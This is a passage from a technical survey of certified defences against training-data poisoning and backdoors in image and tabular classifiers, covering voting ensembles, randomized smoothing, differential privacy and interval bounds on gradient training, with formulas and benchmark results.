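|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
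| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, models that are right only half the time still produce a vote that is right 93.4% of the time, because their wrong answers are spread over the nine other digits. Voting works much less well on CIFAR-10. Going from 50 to 250 parts creates five times as many votes, but the number of changes in the last column falls from nine to five. Even nine changes are only about 0.02% of the training set. With 1,000 parts, fewer than half of the predictions are correct even on clean data.

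The best number of parts depends on the attack the owner expects. In later experiments by Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, 46.4% of test images were classified correctly and certified against ten changes with 50 parts, and 44.3% with 250 parts. Against 20 changes, the figures were 19.4% with 50 parts and 34.0% with 250. With 50 parts, no prediction can be certified against more than 25 changes.

Training many small models is practical. On one graphics processor, the 50 models for CIFAR-10 took about 75 minutes and the 1,200 for MNIST took about six and a half hours, and an owner can train them in parallel. Larger datasets are less well explored. GTSRB has more classes than CIFAR-10 and MNIST but fewer images, and the later image experiments in this section also use at most 60,000 training examples.

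*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that the trade-off between the number of votes and the amount of data behind each vote may be unavoidable. It conjectures that if even the best learner needs *n* clean examples to classify an input accurately, then no defence with *N* training examples can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned ones. Partition aggregation is consistent with this, since dividing the data into parts of size *n* gives *N*/*n* votes. The paper proves the conjecture only in certain cases. If it holds in general, better certificates will have to come from base classifiers that learn from fewer examples. Better data augmentation, which creates extra training images by transformations such as cropping or flipping, doubled the certified robustness of partition aggregation on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB.

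### Bagging

Bagging, an older kind of ensemble, trains each model on a random sample drawn with replacement, so one poisoned example can reach many models. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2021) therefore certifies bagging by bounding how often a sample contains any poisoned examples.

If an attacker alters *r* of *n* training examples, a random sample of *s* examples is free of poison with probability $(1 - r/n)^s$. For MNIST, with 60,000 images, 100 of them altered and samples of 100, this is 84.6%. The other 15.4% of samples contain at least one poisoned image, and in the worst case all the models trained on them switch from the winner to the runner-up. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the probabilities that a model trained on a random clean sample votes for the winner or the runner-up. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the prediction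 is safe if

$$p_a - p_b > 2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^s\right],$$

which in this example requires a lead of about 31 percentage points. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger guarantee is possible without further assumptions about the base learner.

Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly, because there are 60,000<sup>100</sup> possible samples. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models and use their votes to estimate a lower bound for the winner and an upper bound for the runner-up. These estimates can be wrong, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Jia and colleagues set the bounds so that the chance of even one false certificate among the 10,000 test images is at most 0.1%. If the winner's lower bound isn't above the runner-up's upper bound, the classifier abstains.

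With 1,000 models, each trained on a sample of 100 examples, Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 poisoned examples. Sample size involves the same trade-off as the number of parts. Larger samples make each model more accurate but are more likely to contain poison, so certified accuracy starts higher and falls faster as the number of poisoned examples grows. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose significantly when the base classifiers used features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. As with CLIP features for nearest neighbours, the guarantee then assumes that nobody poisoned the pre-trained network.

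Whether bagging or partition aggregation gives the stronger certificate depends partly on the attack. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST results, partition aggregation with 1,200 parts certified 92.1% of test images against 100 insertions or removals, slightly more than bagging. But partition aggregation counts an altered image as two changes, so against 100 altered images it certified only 86.5%, compared with 91.1% for bagging, which counts an altered image once. The two methods were tested in separate studies with different networks, so small differences mean little.

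On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report certified accuracy of more than 46% for partition aggregation with ten poisoned examples and about 34% with 20, compared with less than 40% and 25% for random-sample methods. The comparison slightly favors partition aggregation, because the 46% matches their ensemble of 50 parts and the 34% matches their ensemble of 250, and an owner has to choose one of them in advance.

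### Sharing each example among several models

Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation gets stronger certificates by training several models on each example. It splits the data into *md* small buckets, where *d* is a whole number such as 16. It trains *md* models, each on *d* of the buckets, and uses each bucket in exactly *d* models. Each model still trains on 1/*m* of the data, and each example still influences 1/*m* of the votes, as in partition aggregation with *m* parts.

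The gain comes from knowing which models share a bucket. Suppose that cat leads dog and that a bucket reaches 16 models. If all 16 vote for cat, corrupting the bucket can narrow the lead by 32. If 12 vote for cat and four already vote for dog, it can narrow the lead by only 24, since the attacker gains nothing from the four. In general, the most that corrupting bucket *j* can take off the lead of *a* over *b* is

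$$w_j = 2 \times (\text{its models voting for } a) + (\text{its models voting for neither } a \text{ nor } b).$$

The owner sorts the buckets by $w_j$ and adds up the *e* largest values. If ties go to *a*, the prediction is safe against *e* changes when this sum is no more than the lead. An attacker can do as much damage as the older proof assumes for every change only by changing a bucket whose models all vote for the winner, and such buckets become rarer as *d* grows.

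With *d* at 32, the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed. The benefit is small or absent for most images. On CIFAR-10 with *m* at 50, 37.9% of test images got a larger certificate, by an average of about one change. The method requires *d* times as much training. If *d* grew without limit, it would become a form of bagging in which every example enters every sample independently with probability 1/*m*.

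### A run-off between the top two labels

A majority vote ignores how the models that chose other labels score the top two. In the example with 250 parts, 40 models voted for neither cat nor dog. *Run-Off Election* adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of the top two labels it scores higher. These scores are available because a neural network computes one for every label before picking the highest. If 28 of those 40 models score cat above dog, cat wins the run-off by 178 to 72. With ties going to cat, cat would still win after 53 changes to the second-round vote, compared with 45 changes under the majority vote.

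The certificate can be smaller than 53, because the attacker has two other options. The first is to keep cat out of the run-off by raising two labels above it in the first round. A model that switches from cat to one of these labels narrows cat's lead over that label by two and over the other by one, and a short calculation finds how to divide the switches between the labels so that the fewest are needed. If the third-placed label has 20 votes, raising it and dog above cat takes 74 changes. The second option is to replace dog in the run-off with a label that does better against cat. The final certificate is based on whichever of the three routes needs the fewest changes.

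Adding the run-off to partition aggregation raised the certified share by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB, with no extra training. The run-off can also be added to Finite Aggregation. For 250 parts on CIFAR-10, training took about three hours for partition aggregation with a run-off and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with *d* at 16. The faster method still gave better certificates at large budgets. At small budgets it sometimes did slightly worse, because the run-off also counts votes from models that have little information about the image.

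*Run-Off Election* also tests a simple way of using more compute for training, which is to train *d* models with different random seeds on each part and average their scores before the vote. The table below gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that were classified correctly and certified. In the last three rows, *d* is 32 for 50 parts and 16 for 250 parts.

| Method | 50 parts, 10 changes | 50 parts, 20 changes | 250 parts, 10 changes | 250 parts, 20 changes | 250 parts, 50 changes |
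|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition aggregation | 46.4 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 34.0 | 13.6 |
| Finite Aggregation | 50.3 | 19.9 | 46.5 | 37.6 | 15.8 |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 52.6 | 22.0 | 48.3 | 40.7 | 20.5 |
| Averaged models with run-off | 61.5 | 47.6 | 46.9 | 39.5 | 19.8 |

The 47.6% is the most striking result, almost 28 points above Finite Aggregation. Most of that gain comes from averaging, since the run-off added at most 3.7 points to averaged models on CIFAR-10. The figure calls for some caution because it was 27.5% with 16 models per part instead of 32, whereas doubling the number of models made almost no difference with 250 parts or on GTSRB.

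### One budget for a whole test set

Joint certification improved the accuracy bounds for nearest neighbours by making all the test images share one budget. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how joint certification can also help ensembles.

For example, three models vote on three test images, each with two possible labels. Models 1 and 2 are right about the first image, models 2 and 3 about the second, and models 1 and 3 about the third. The correct label wins each vote two to one, so corrupting a single model can overturn any of the three predictions, and none can be certified individually. But whichever model the attacker corrupts, one image keeps both its correct votes, so at least one of the three predictions stays correct.

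For a real ensemble, Chen and colleagues write the attack as an integer program. Each model has a variable that is 1 if the attacker corrupts it and 0 otherwise. The program maximizes the number of overturned predictions, and the attacker's budget limits how many variables can be 1. Its solution is the exact worst case given only the votes and which examples each model saw.

Solving the program exactly is too slow for 10,000 images with ten labels. Chen and colleagues therefore split the test set into small groups, solve each group separately and add up the losses. The sum is still a valid bound, but a looser one, because it lets the attacker choose a different set of models for each group. If each group contains only one image, the bound is the same as the one from individual certificates.

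On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, individual certificates guaranteed 4,705 correct predictions out of 10,000 under ten insertions or removals. Calculating the guarantee jointly within groups of test inputs raised this to 5,113, while running the solver on the whole test set until its time limit gave only 4,848. The gain is small when very few changes are allowed. For a single change, Wang and colleagues calculated an exact worst-case accuracy of 68.8% on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, compared with 67.9% from individual certificates.

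Chen and colleagues also show why random sampling is a poor choice for an ensemble with few models. They trained 50 models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, giving each model a sample one-fiftieth the size of the data. With random sampling, an image appears in one sample on average, but a few appear in six or more by chance, and five such images can reach over half of the models. No prediction was then safe against a budget of five. When a hash function assigned the images instead, 8,635 of 10,000 test predictions were correct and individually certified at the same budget.

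### Looking inside the base classifiers

All these certificates assume that one bad example can control a model's vote, which is very pessimistic when a part holds thousands of examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation for each base classifier. Its method, EnsembleCert, covers only label flips.

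For each part *i* and each label *c*, EnsembleCert needs the smallest number of label flips within the part that would make its model vote for *c*. Call this number $\rho_i(c)$. It is zero for the label the model already predicts. The cheapest way for a rival *b* to overtake the winner *a* is then

$$\min_{v_1, \ldots, v_m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i(v_i) \quad \text{such that } b \text{ overtakes } a \text{ when model } i \text{ votes for } v_i.$$

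The certificate is one less than the lowest such cost over all rivals.

Suppose five models vote four to one for cat over dog, and these are the only labels. To change the prediction, an attacker has to turn two of the cat voters. The usual certificate covers only one flip, because it assumes that two flips could turn two voters. But if turning the four cat voters takes 6, 8, 9 and 12 flips, the smallest successful attack needs 6 + 8 = 14, so the prediction is safe against up to 13.

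With more than two labels, the attacker can also take a vote from cat without giving it to dog. This may require less change to the training data, but it narrows the gap by one vote instead of two. Finding the combination that closes the gap with the least change is a knapsack problem, a standard problem of choosing items that give enough value for the least weight. Because each option narrows the gap by at most two votes, the time to solve it grows only with the square of the number of parts.

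The difficult step is finding the numbers $\rho_i(c)$. Mohgaonkar and colleagues mainly use idealized, infinitely wide neural networks, for which they can compute tight bounds on these numbers. With strongly regularized networks, which are trained not to fit individual labels closely, they found that splitting the data into a few large parts worked better than splitting it into many small ones. The "median" is the number of flips after which half of the correctly classified test images are still classified correctly.

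| Dataset | Few parts | Median | Many parts | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

The usual certificate cannot exceed 5 flips with 10 parts or 6 flips with 12, so nearly all of the guarantee in the "few parts" column comes from analyzing the models' internals. On CIFAR-10, the gain is 26.5% with a hundredth as many parts.

These gains are relative to the same kind of network with more parts. Levine and Feizi's label-flip ensemble, which uses different base classifiers, obtained larger certificates, tolerating 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and 485 on MNIST with 1,200. Their measure is also stricter, since it requires half of all test images to be correct and certified, rather than half of those classified correctly.

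EnsembleCert gains little when the base classifiers are fragile. With weak regularization, a few flips can change even a model trained on a large part of the data, so the old assumption is nearly right and adding parts helps again. The calculation also takes longer than counting votes. On CIFAR-10, it took from about five seconds per test image with 50 parts to just under two minutes with 500.

The bounds for infinitely wide networks are only approximate for networks of ordinary width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested small linear networks, using a different method to bound each model, and certified accuracy again improved substantially over the usual certificate. Because this bounding method is slow, they could use it only with small numbers of parts. EnsembleCert could in principle also cover altered images, but there is no efficient way yet to count how many each model can withstand.

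It may be better not to split the data at all. In several experiments, a single robust model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. On the ones and sevens from MNIST, the single model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips where the best ensemble's was zero. Among these methods, splitting is still the only option when the owner can't analyse the base classifier, as is the case for most deep networks in use.

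### Predicting numbers and classifying networks

*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proves that partition aggregation also works for predicting numbers if the ensemble takes the median instead of a vote. Suppose 251 models estimate the price of a house and 171 of the estimates are below $300,000. The median is the 126th-lowest estimate, so it stays below $300,000 unless an attacker raises at least 46 of the 171 to $300,000 or more. Each insertion or removal affects only one model, so 45 changes cannot raise the median to $300,000.

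Data that form a network need more care because one record can affect how a model treats its neighbours. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition aggregation to such data. The hash must still assign each item to a part independently of any other item that an attacker could change. The method assigns each link to a part according to the features of the two records it connects. If the features are trustworthy, an attacker who adds a false link or changes a label affects only one part.

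Some engineers use partition aggregation without its certificates. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) reports that the attacker's intended misclassifications stayed below 1% when up to 15% of the training data was poisoned, and reached 28% when 40% was poisoned. At such rates, almost every part of any reasonable size contains poisoned examples, so the vote margin guarantees nothing. Any protection must come from the base classifiers' resistance to bad examples, and a different attack might overcome that resistance.

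## Adding randomness to training

Partition aggregation keeps each bad example away from most of the models, while randomized smoothing lets bad examples reach every model but masks their effect with noise. The owner makes many copies of the training set, changes each copy at random, trains a model on each and predicts the label with the most votes. If the random changes are large compared with the attacker's, noisy copies of the clean data look much like noisy copies of the poisoned data. Models trained on either kind then vote in similar proportions, so a label with a clear lead in one case also leads in the other.

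The lead must be large enough for cat to win even in the worst case. Suppose that 95% of the models trained on noisy copies of the suspect data vote for cat. The most harmful learner that fits this figure votes for dog on the noisy datasets that are most typical of the clean data and least typical of the suspect data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other learner that fits the figure could give cat a lower share of the vote on the clean data. If cat wins with this learner, it also wins with the real one, whatever kind of model that is. Bagging, which Jia and colleagues certified, is a similar method that randomizes which examples each model receives.

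### Flipping labels at random

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, use this idea against wrong labels. Their method flips each training label with probability *q*. Suppose there are two labels, and the winner has a share *p* of the vote. Then *r* wrong labels cannot change the winner if

$$r \;\le\; \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

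The numerator is zero for an evenly split vote and grows as the vote becomes more one-sided. The denominator shrinks as *q* approaches one half, because heavy noise makes two sets of labels harder to tell apart. When *p* is 0.99, the formula certifies four flips with *q* at 0.3 and none with *q* at 0.1. But more noise also makes the models less accurate and the vote less one-sided, so the owner has to balance these effects when choosing *q*.

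Estimating *p* from a sample of trained models severely limits how many flips the owner can certify. Even if 1,000 models all agree, the owner can be 99.9% sure only that *p* is above 0.993. With *q* at 0.3, that is enough to certify five flips. A tighter calculation in the same paper certifies about twice as many, but it still could not certify hundreds.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid both the sampling and the repeated training by using a least-squares classifier on fixed features. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, as in Meyer and colleagues' later work on linear regression. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the classifier predicts 1 when the sum is above one half. Random flips turn the sum into a sum of independent random terms. The Chernoff bound, a standard tool for such sums, then limits the probability of the opposite prediction:

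$$\Pr\Big[\sum_i z_i \tilde{y}_i \le \tfrac{1}{2}\Big] \;\le\; \min_{t>0}\; e^{t/2} \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t z_i \tilde{y}_i}\big],$$

where $z_i$ is the weight of training label *i* and $\tilde{y}_i$ is that label after the random flip. A computer can find the best *t* quickly, so certifying a prediction takes about as long as making one. The certificate also has no sampling error.

One test used Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, with features from a network trained without images of either animal. For over 99% of the test images, flipping 23 or fewer training labels was enough to change an undefended classifier's prediction. With *q* at 0.0001, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips for 81.3% of the test images. By the formula, such a certificate requires the losing label's share of the vote to be below about 10<sup>−184</sup>,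 which is too small to establish by sampling models. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stayed above random guessing up to 427 flips, or nearly 1% of the training labels.

The proof treats the ridge penalty as fixed, but in the experiments Rosenfeld and colleagues set it partly by how well a linear model fits the training labels, so wrong labels could shift it slightly. For a linear classifier with two labels, the owner may not need noise, because the exact formula from Meyer and colleagues gives the number of label flips the ordinary classifier can withstand.

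### Noise on images and triggers

The choice of noise determines which attacks the certificate covers. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, notes that noise other than label flips can certify against other kinds of poisoning. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every training example. If an attacker has shifted the features of example *i* by $\delta_i$, the prediction is safe when

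$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2} \;<\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big).$$

Here $p_a$ and $p_b$ are bounds on the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. With σ at 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit on the total change is 0.64. If an attacker puts the same pattern on *r* images, the guarantee holds as long as the pattern's size is below 0.64/√*r*. For a pattern of size 0.1, it holds for up to 41 images.

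These patterns are very faint. If black is 0 and white is 1, a pattern of size 0.1 changes one pixel by a tenth of the full range. A white square five pixels wide on a black background has size 5. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models would certify a total change of only about 1.2 at this noise level, so the method cannot certify anything against such a square.

Weber and colleagues also found that models trained on noisy images were inaccurate on clean test images. They therefore add noise to the test image too, using a hash of each trained model to choose it. The same model always adds the same noise, so the proof still applies. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, adding this noise raised certified accuracy at small pattern sizes from around 20% to around 80%.

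The main tests used 1,000 pre-trained networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, fine-tuned on only 0.1% of the training images, and 200 networks for ImageNette. Among test images on which a backdoor attack with a pattern of size 0.1 had fooled an ordinary model, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified for 23% to 25% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for 9% to 16% on ImageNette. With or without a certificate, it classified 30% to 43% of these images correctly. Accuracy on clean images fell by about four points at most.

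For nearest-neighbour classifiers, an algorithm can calculate each label's exact probability under the noise without sampling, provided distances are rounded to a fixed number of levels. With three neighbours, this took about 2.5 seconds per input. On Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by word frequencies, the method certified 33% to 42% of the inputs on which the attack had worked. On raw images it certified less than 2%.

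The RAB certificate does not account for false labels, because it compares the poisoned images with clean images that carry the same labels. Many backdoor attacks also relabel the images that carry the trigger. In those cases, the certificate guarantees only that the trigger pattern did not change the prediction, though the false labels may still have changed it.

### Combining noise with random samples

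*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) covers poisoning of both labels and features. Each model is trained on a random sample of the data, as in bagging, with some of the sample's features and labels randomly changed. Most poisoned examples never enter a given sample, and the noise partly hides those that do. Against backdoor attacks, the method also adds noise to the test input. Its certificate is stronger than RAB's because it guarantees that a poisoned model gives an input with the trigger the same label that a clean model would give that input without the trigger.

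The table gives the percentage of MNIST test images whose predictions were both correct and certified, with no trigger present at test time. The noise level is the probability of changing each pixel, and the column headings give percentages of the training set.

| Method | No poison | One pixel per image, 0.5% | One pixel, 1% | One pixel, 2% | Any change, 0.13% | Any change, 0.53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
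| Bagging | 94.5 | 66.8 | 0 | 0 | 90.8 | 61.5 |
| BagFlip, 10% noise | 93.6 | 76.0 | 27.7 | 0 | 89.5 | 56.7 |
| BagFlip, 20% noise | 90.7 | 73.9 | 46.2 | 24.2 | 84.1 | 39.2 |

Noise helps a lot if the attacker can alter only one pixel per image but hurts if they can alter the whole image. With 20% noise, bagging alone was better once the attacker could change eight pixels per image. Before adding noise, the owner therefore needs a good reason to believe that the attacker's changes are small.

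Zhang and colleagues did much better than RAB against backdoor attacks on problems with two classes. On MNIST zeros and ones, with 1.5% of the training images poisoned and a one-pixel trigger, they certified 96.5% of test images using 20% noise, while RAB certified none. On two classes of CIFAR-10 with 0.1% poisoned, they certified up to 34.6%. But on all ten classes, and on the malware dataset EMBER, the backdoor certificates were almost zero.

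### Differential privacy as a certificate

Vos and colleagues used pure differential privacy to bound the accuracy of decision trees. Under pure differential privacy, changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing too much about any one person in the data, but it can also certify single predictions.

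Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply the limit once for each changed example. After *k* changes, an attacker's expected cost, which measures how far the model is from the attacker's goal, can have shrunk by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If the cost is 1 when the model gives an input a certain label and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of that label. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the winner's and runner-up's probabilities. After *k* changes, the winner has at least $e^{-k\varepsilon}p_a$ and the runner-up at most $e^{k\varepsilon}p_b$, so the winner stays ahead if

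$$k < \frac{\ln(p_a/p_b)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the labels have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The formula gives 10.99, so the prediction is safe against ten changes. In the worst case after ten, the winner's probability is 0.9/*e* ≈ 0.331 and the runner-up's is 0.1*e* ≈ 0.272. After eleven, the bounds are 0.2996 and 0.3004, so the certificate fails.

This calculation leaves some information unused, because 0.331 and 0.272 don't add up to 1. All the other labels together start with a probability of 0.1, which $k$ changes can raise to at most 0.1 × $e^{k\varepsilon}$. After 16 changes this limit is 0.495, so the winner must still have more than half. The same private learner is therefore certified against 16 changes.

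The certificate applies to the most probable label over many training runs, so a single private model could still be one of the 10% that give the other answer. The owner must also estimate the probabilities by training many models, which brings back the sampling error.

Most private neural networks satisfy only a weaker condition, in which the probability may change by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ plus a small amount δ. This extra amount builds up with every changed training example. If δ is 0.01 in the example above, comparing the two labels gives a certificate for eight changes instead of ten. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker who makes enough changes might reduce the cost to zero under this condition, which is impossible under pure privacy.

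As with Vos and colleagues' trees, the noise needed for a small ε lowers accuracy. Private neural networks are usually trained with DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent that limits each example's influence on a training step and adds noise to the step. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, trained CIFAR-10 networks this way with ε = 1 and got about 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for ordinary training. Even under pure privacy, the formula with ε = 1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 certifies only one changed example. Actual attacks seem to do less damage than the theory allows, as Ma and colleagues found when they designed attacks against simpler private learners.

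### Tighter certificates from private training

A single pair of ε and δ describes a noisy training process only roughly. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the whole privacy profile instead, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. If δ(ε) is the profile for the attacker's full budget, the prediction is safe when

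$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_a - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) \;+\; \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_b - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) \;>\; 1.$$

The first term is a lower bound on the winner's probability after the attack, and the second is a lower bound on the probability of getting any label other than the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner must still be ahead of the runner-up. Negative values of ε are also allowed, and in the pure-privacy example they give the certificate for 16 changes.

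The method also gains precision by treating additions and removals separately. For a budget of two changes, it checks two additions, two removals, and one of each. With DP-SGD, it certified more on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than an earlier kind of analysis. The paper also reports an error in that earlier analysis, by Liu and colleagues, which did not account for how several changed examples can together have a larger effect on each training step. The paper therefore also compares its method with a corrected version of the analysis.

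Privacy profiles also let an owner combine different sources of randomness. The owner can train with DP-SGD, add noise to the test image, and calculate one certificate that covers both planted examples and a faint trigger. The same approach works for partition aggregation if we treat it as picking one of *N* parts at random. With *R* insertions or removals, the chance of picking an affected part is at most *R*/*N*. However, certifying DP-SGD still requires training many models, and the certificates weaken as training makes more passes over the data.

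### Removing the noise before training

Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct and alters the images too faintly for a person to notice. The attacker usually wants the model to misclassify one chosen test image. In *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, Hong and colleagues add noise to every training image and then remove it with a diffusion model, a neural network that can turn noise into realistic images. Removing the noise also removes much of the attacker's pattern, and the model learns from natural-looking images. The smoothing proof allows any processing after the noise is added, as long as the attacker can't influence the diffusion model.

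If the winning label has a share of at least $p_a$, the certificate covers a total change to all training images of up to

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_a).$$

Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models to calculate such certificates. Each model took 15 seconds to train, for a total of 1.7 days on one graphics processor. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot.

They also tested the defence against seven attacks. Poison Frogs, Convex Polytope, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew target a single image, and the other three install backdoors. The attacker could alter up to 1% of the training images, changing each pixel by at most 16 of its 256 levels, and knew the model's architecture. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

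| Attack | No defence | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 68.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Convex Polytope | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Label-Consistent Backdoor | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Witches' Brew | 65.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sleeper Agent (backdoor) | 35.0% | 17.0% | 8.0% |

In the first five rows, the victim fine-tuned a pre-trained network, and accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent attack networks trained from scratch, and their accuracy fell from 92% to about 86% with σ at 0.1 and to about 72% with σ at 0.25. The defence was less reliable when the attacker's limit applied to the overall change in each image rather than to each pixel. Under that limit, Sleeper Agent succeeded 66.5% of the time with σ at 0.1, compared with 40.5% without any defence.

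These successes are experimental and go far beyond what the certificate covers. If all 10,000 models agreed, the certificate at the largest noise level (σ = 1) would cover a total change of about 3.2, with an error rate of 0.1%. The attacks with an overall limit could change a single image by 3.5 to 6.5 and could alter hundreds of images. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that attacks fail at sizes the certificate doesn't cover, and suggest that either the attacks are weak or the proof is loose.

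The certificate doesn't cover triggers in the test image, changed labels, or added or removed images. To recover lost accuracy, Hong and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, training for a few passes on the original, possibly poisoned images before continuing on the denoised ones. They write that the guarantee still holds, but this undermines it because the smoothing proof requires adding noise to every training image before the network sees it. Starting from a network pre-trained on separate data avoids this problem.

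### Choosing between the guarantees

Gaussian noise can in principle protect against small changes to every training image, whereas partition aggregation offers no protection once every part contains an altered example. In practice, the changes must be tiny. If the total of 0.64 from the RAB example is spread evenly over the 60,000 training images of MNIST, each image can change by only 0.0026, which is less than one grey level in one pixel. Differential privacy, bagging and partition aggregation are better suited to defending against an attacker who can replace a few whole images.

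Like bagging, the smoothed classifiers depend on estimated vote shares, except for Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear classifier and the exact nearest-neighbour method. Keeping the total risk of a false certificate low across many predictions makes each certificate weaker. To limit the chance of any false certificate among 10,000 predictions to 0.1%, the owner can allow each one an error rate of one in ten million. A unanimous vote of 1,000 models then gives a lower bound of 0.984 on the vote share, compared with 0.993 for a single prediction with an error rate of 0.1%.

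Once that allowance runs out, the owner has to train a new set of models to keep the same guarantee, whereas a deterministic ensemble can keep issuing certificates with the same models. Zhang and colleagues needed about 16 hours on one graphics processor to train 1,000 models for MNIST, one of the easiest image datasets.

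## Bounding every step of neural network training

Voting ensembles and smoothed classifiers replace an ordinary neural network with many models. Certifying a single network requires a proof about gradient descent. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) follows training step by step and bounds the values each parameter could take. Drews and colleagues used intervals in a similar way for decision trees, but a tree applies only a few tests to an input, while a network may have millions of parameters that change at every step.

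### An interval for every parameter

Training divides the data into batches and adjusts the parameters after each one. For every example in the batch, it calculates a gradient, which gives the rate at which the example's loss rises as a parameter increases. It then moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average gradient. With a batch of *b* examples, gradients $g_i$ and a learning rate α, the step is

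$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\alpha}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i(\theta).$$

Sosnin and colleagues replace θ with an interval $[\theta_L, \theta_U]$. At the start it contains a single value, because they fix the starting weights. For each batch they find a lower bound $\Delta_L$ and an upper bound $\Delta_U$ on the average gradient, and update the interval:

$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha \Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha \Delta_L.$$

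The bounds on the gradient have to allow for poison in the current batch and for the uncertainty in the parameters caused by poison in earlier batches. If they do, the final intervals contain the trained network's parameters for every possible dataset.

The method bounds the gradients by repeating the network's calculations using intervals instead of single numbers. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, so a weight in [0.9, 1.1] and an input in [2, 3] give a product in [1.8, 3.3]. Continuing through the layers gives a range for the network's output, and working backwards from the loss gives a range for each gradient.

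Label flips loosen the bounds so much because they widen the range of possible derivatives in the backward calculation. For the usual classification loss, the derivative with respect to a label's score is the predicted probability of that label, minus 1 if the example carries the label. If the probability is between 0.6 and 0.7 and the example carries the label, the derivative is between −0.4 and −0.3. If the label may have been flipped, the derivative could be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.7. In one test on a small network with 128 hidden neurons, allowing five flipped labels gave bounds about as wide as allowing small feature changes to 200 examples.

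Sosnin and colleagues also adapt CROWN, a technique that bounds a network's output with linear functions instead of intervals. CROWN's bounds tend to be tighter for deep networks, while interval bounds can be tighter for shallow, wide ones, so the method calculates both and keeps the tighter bound.

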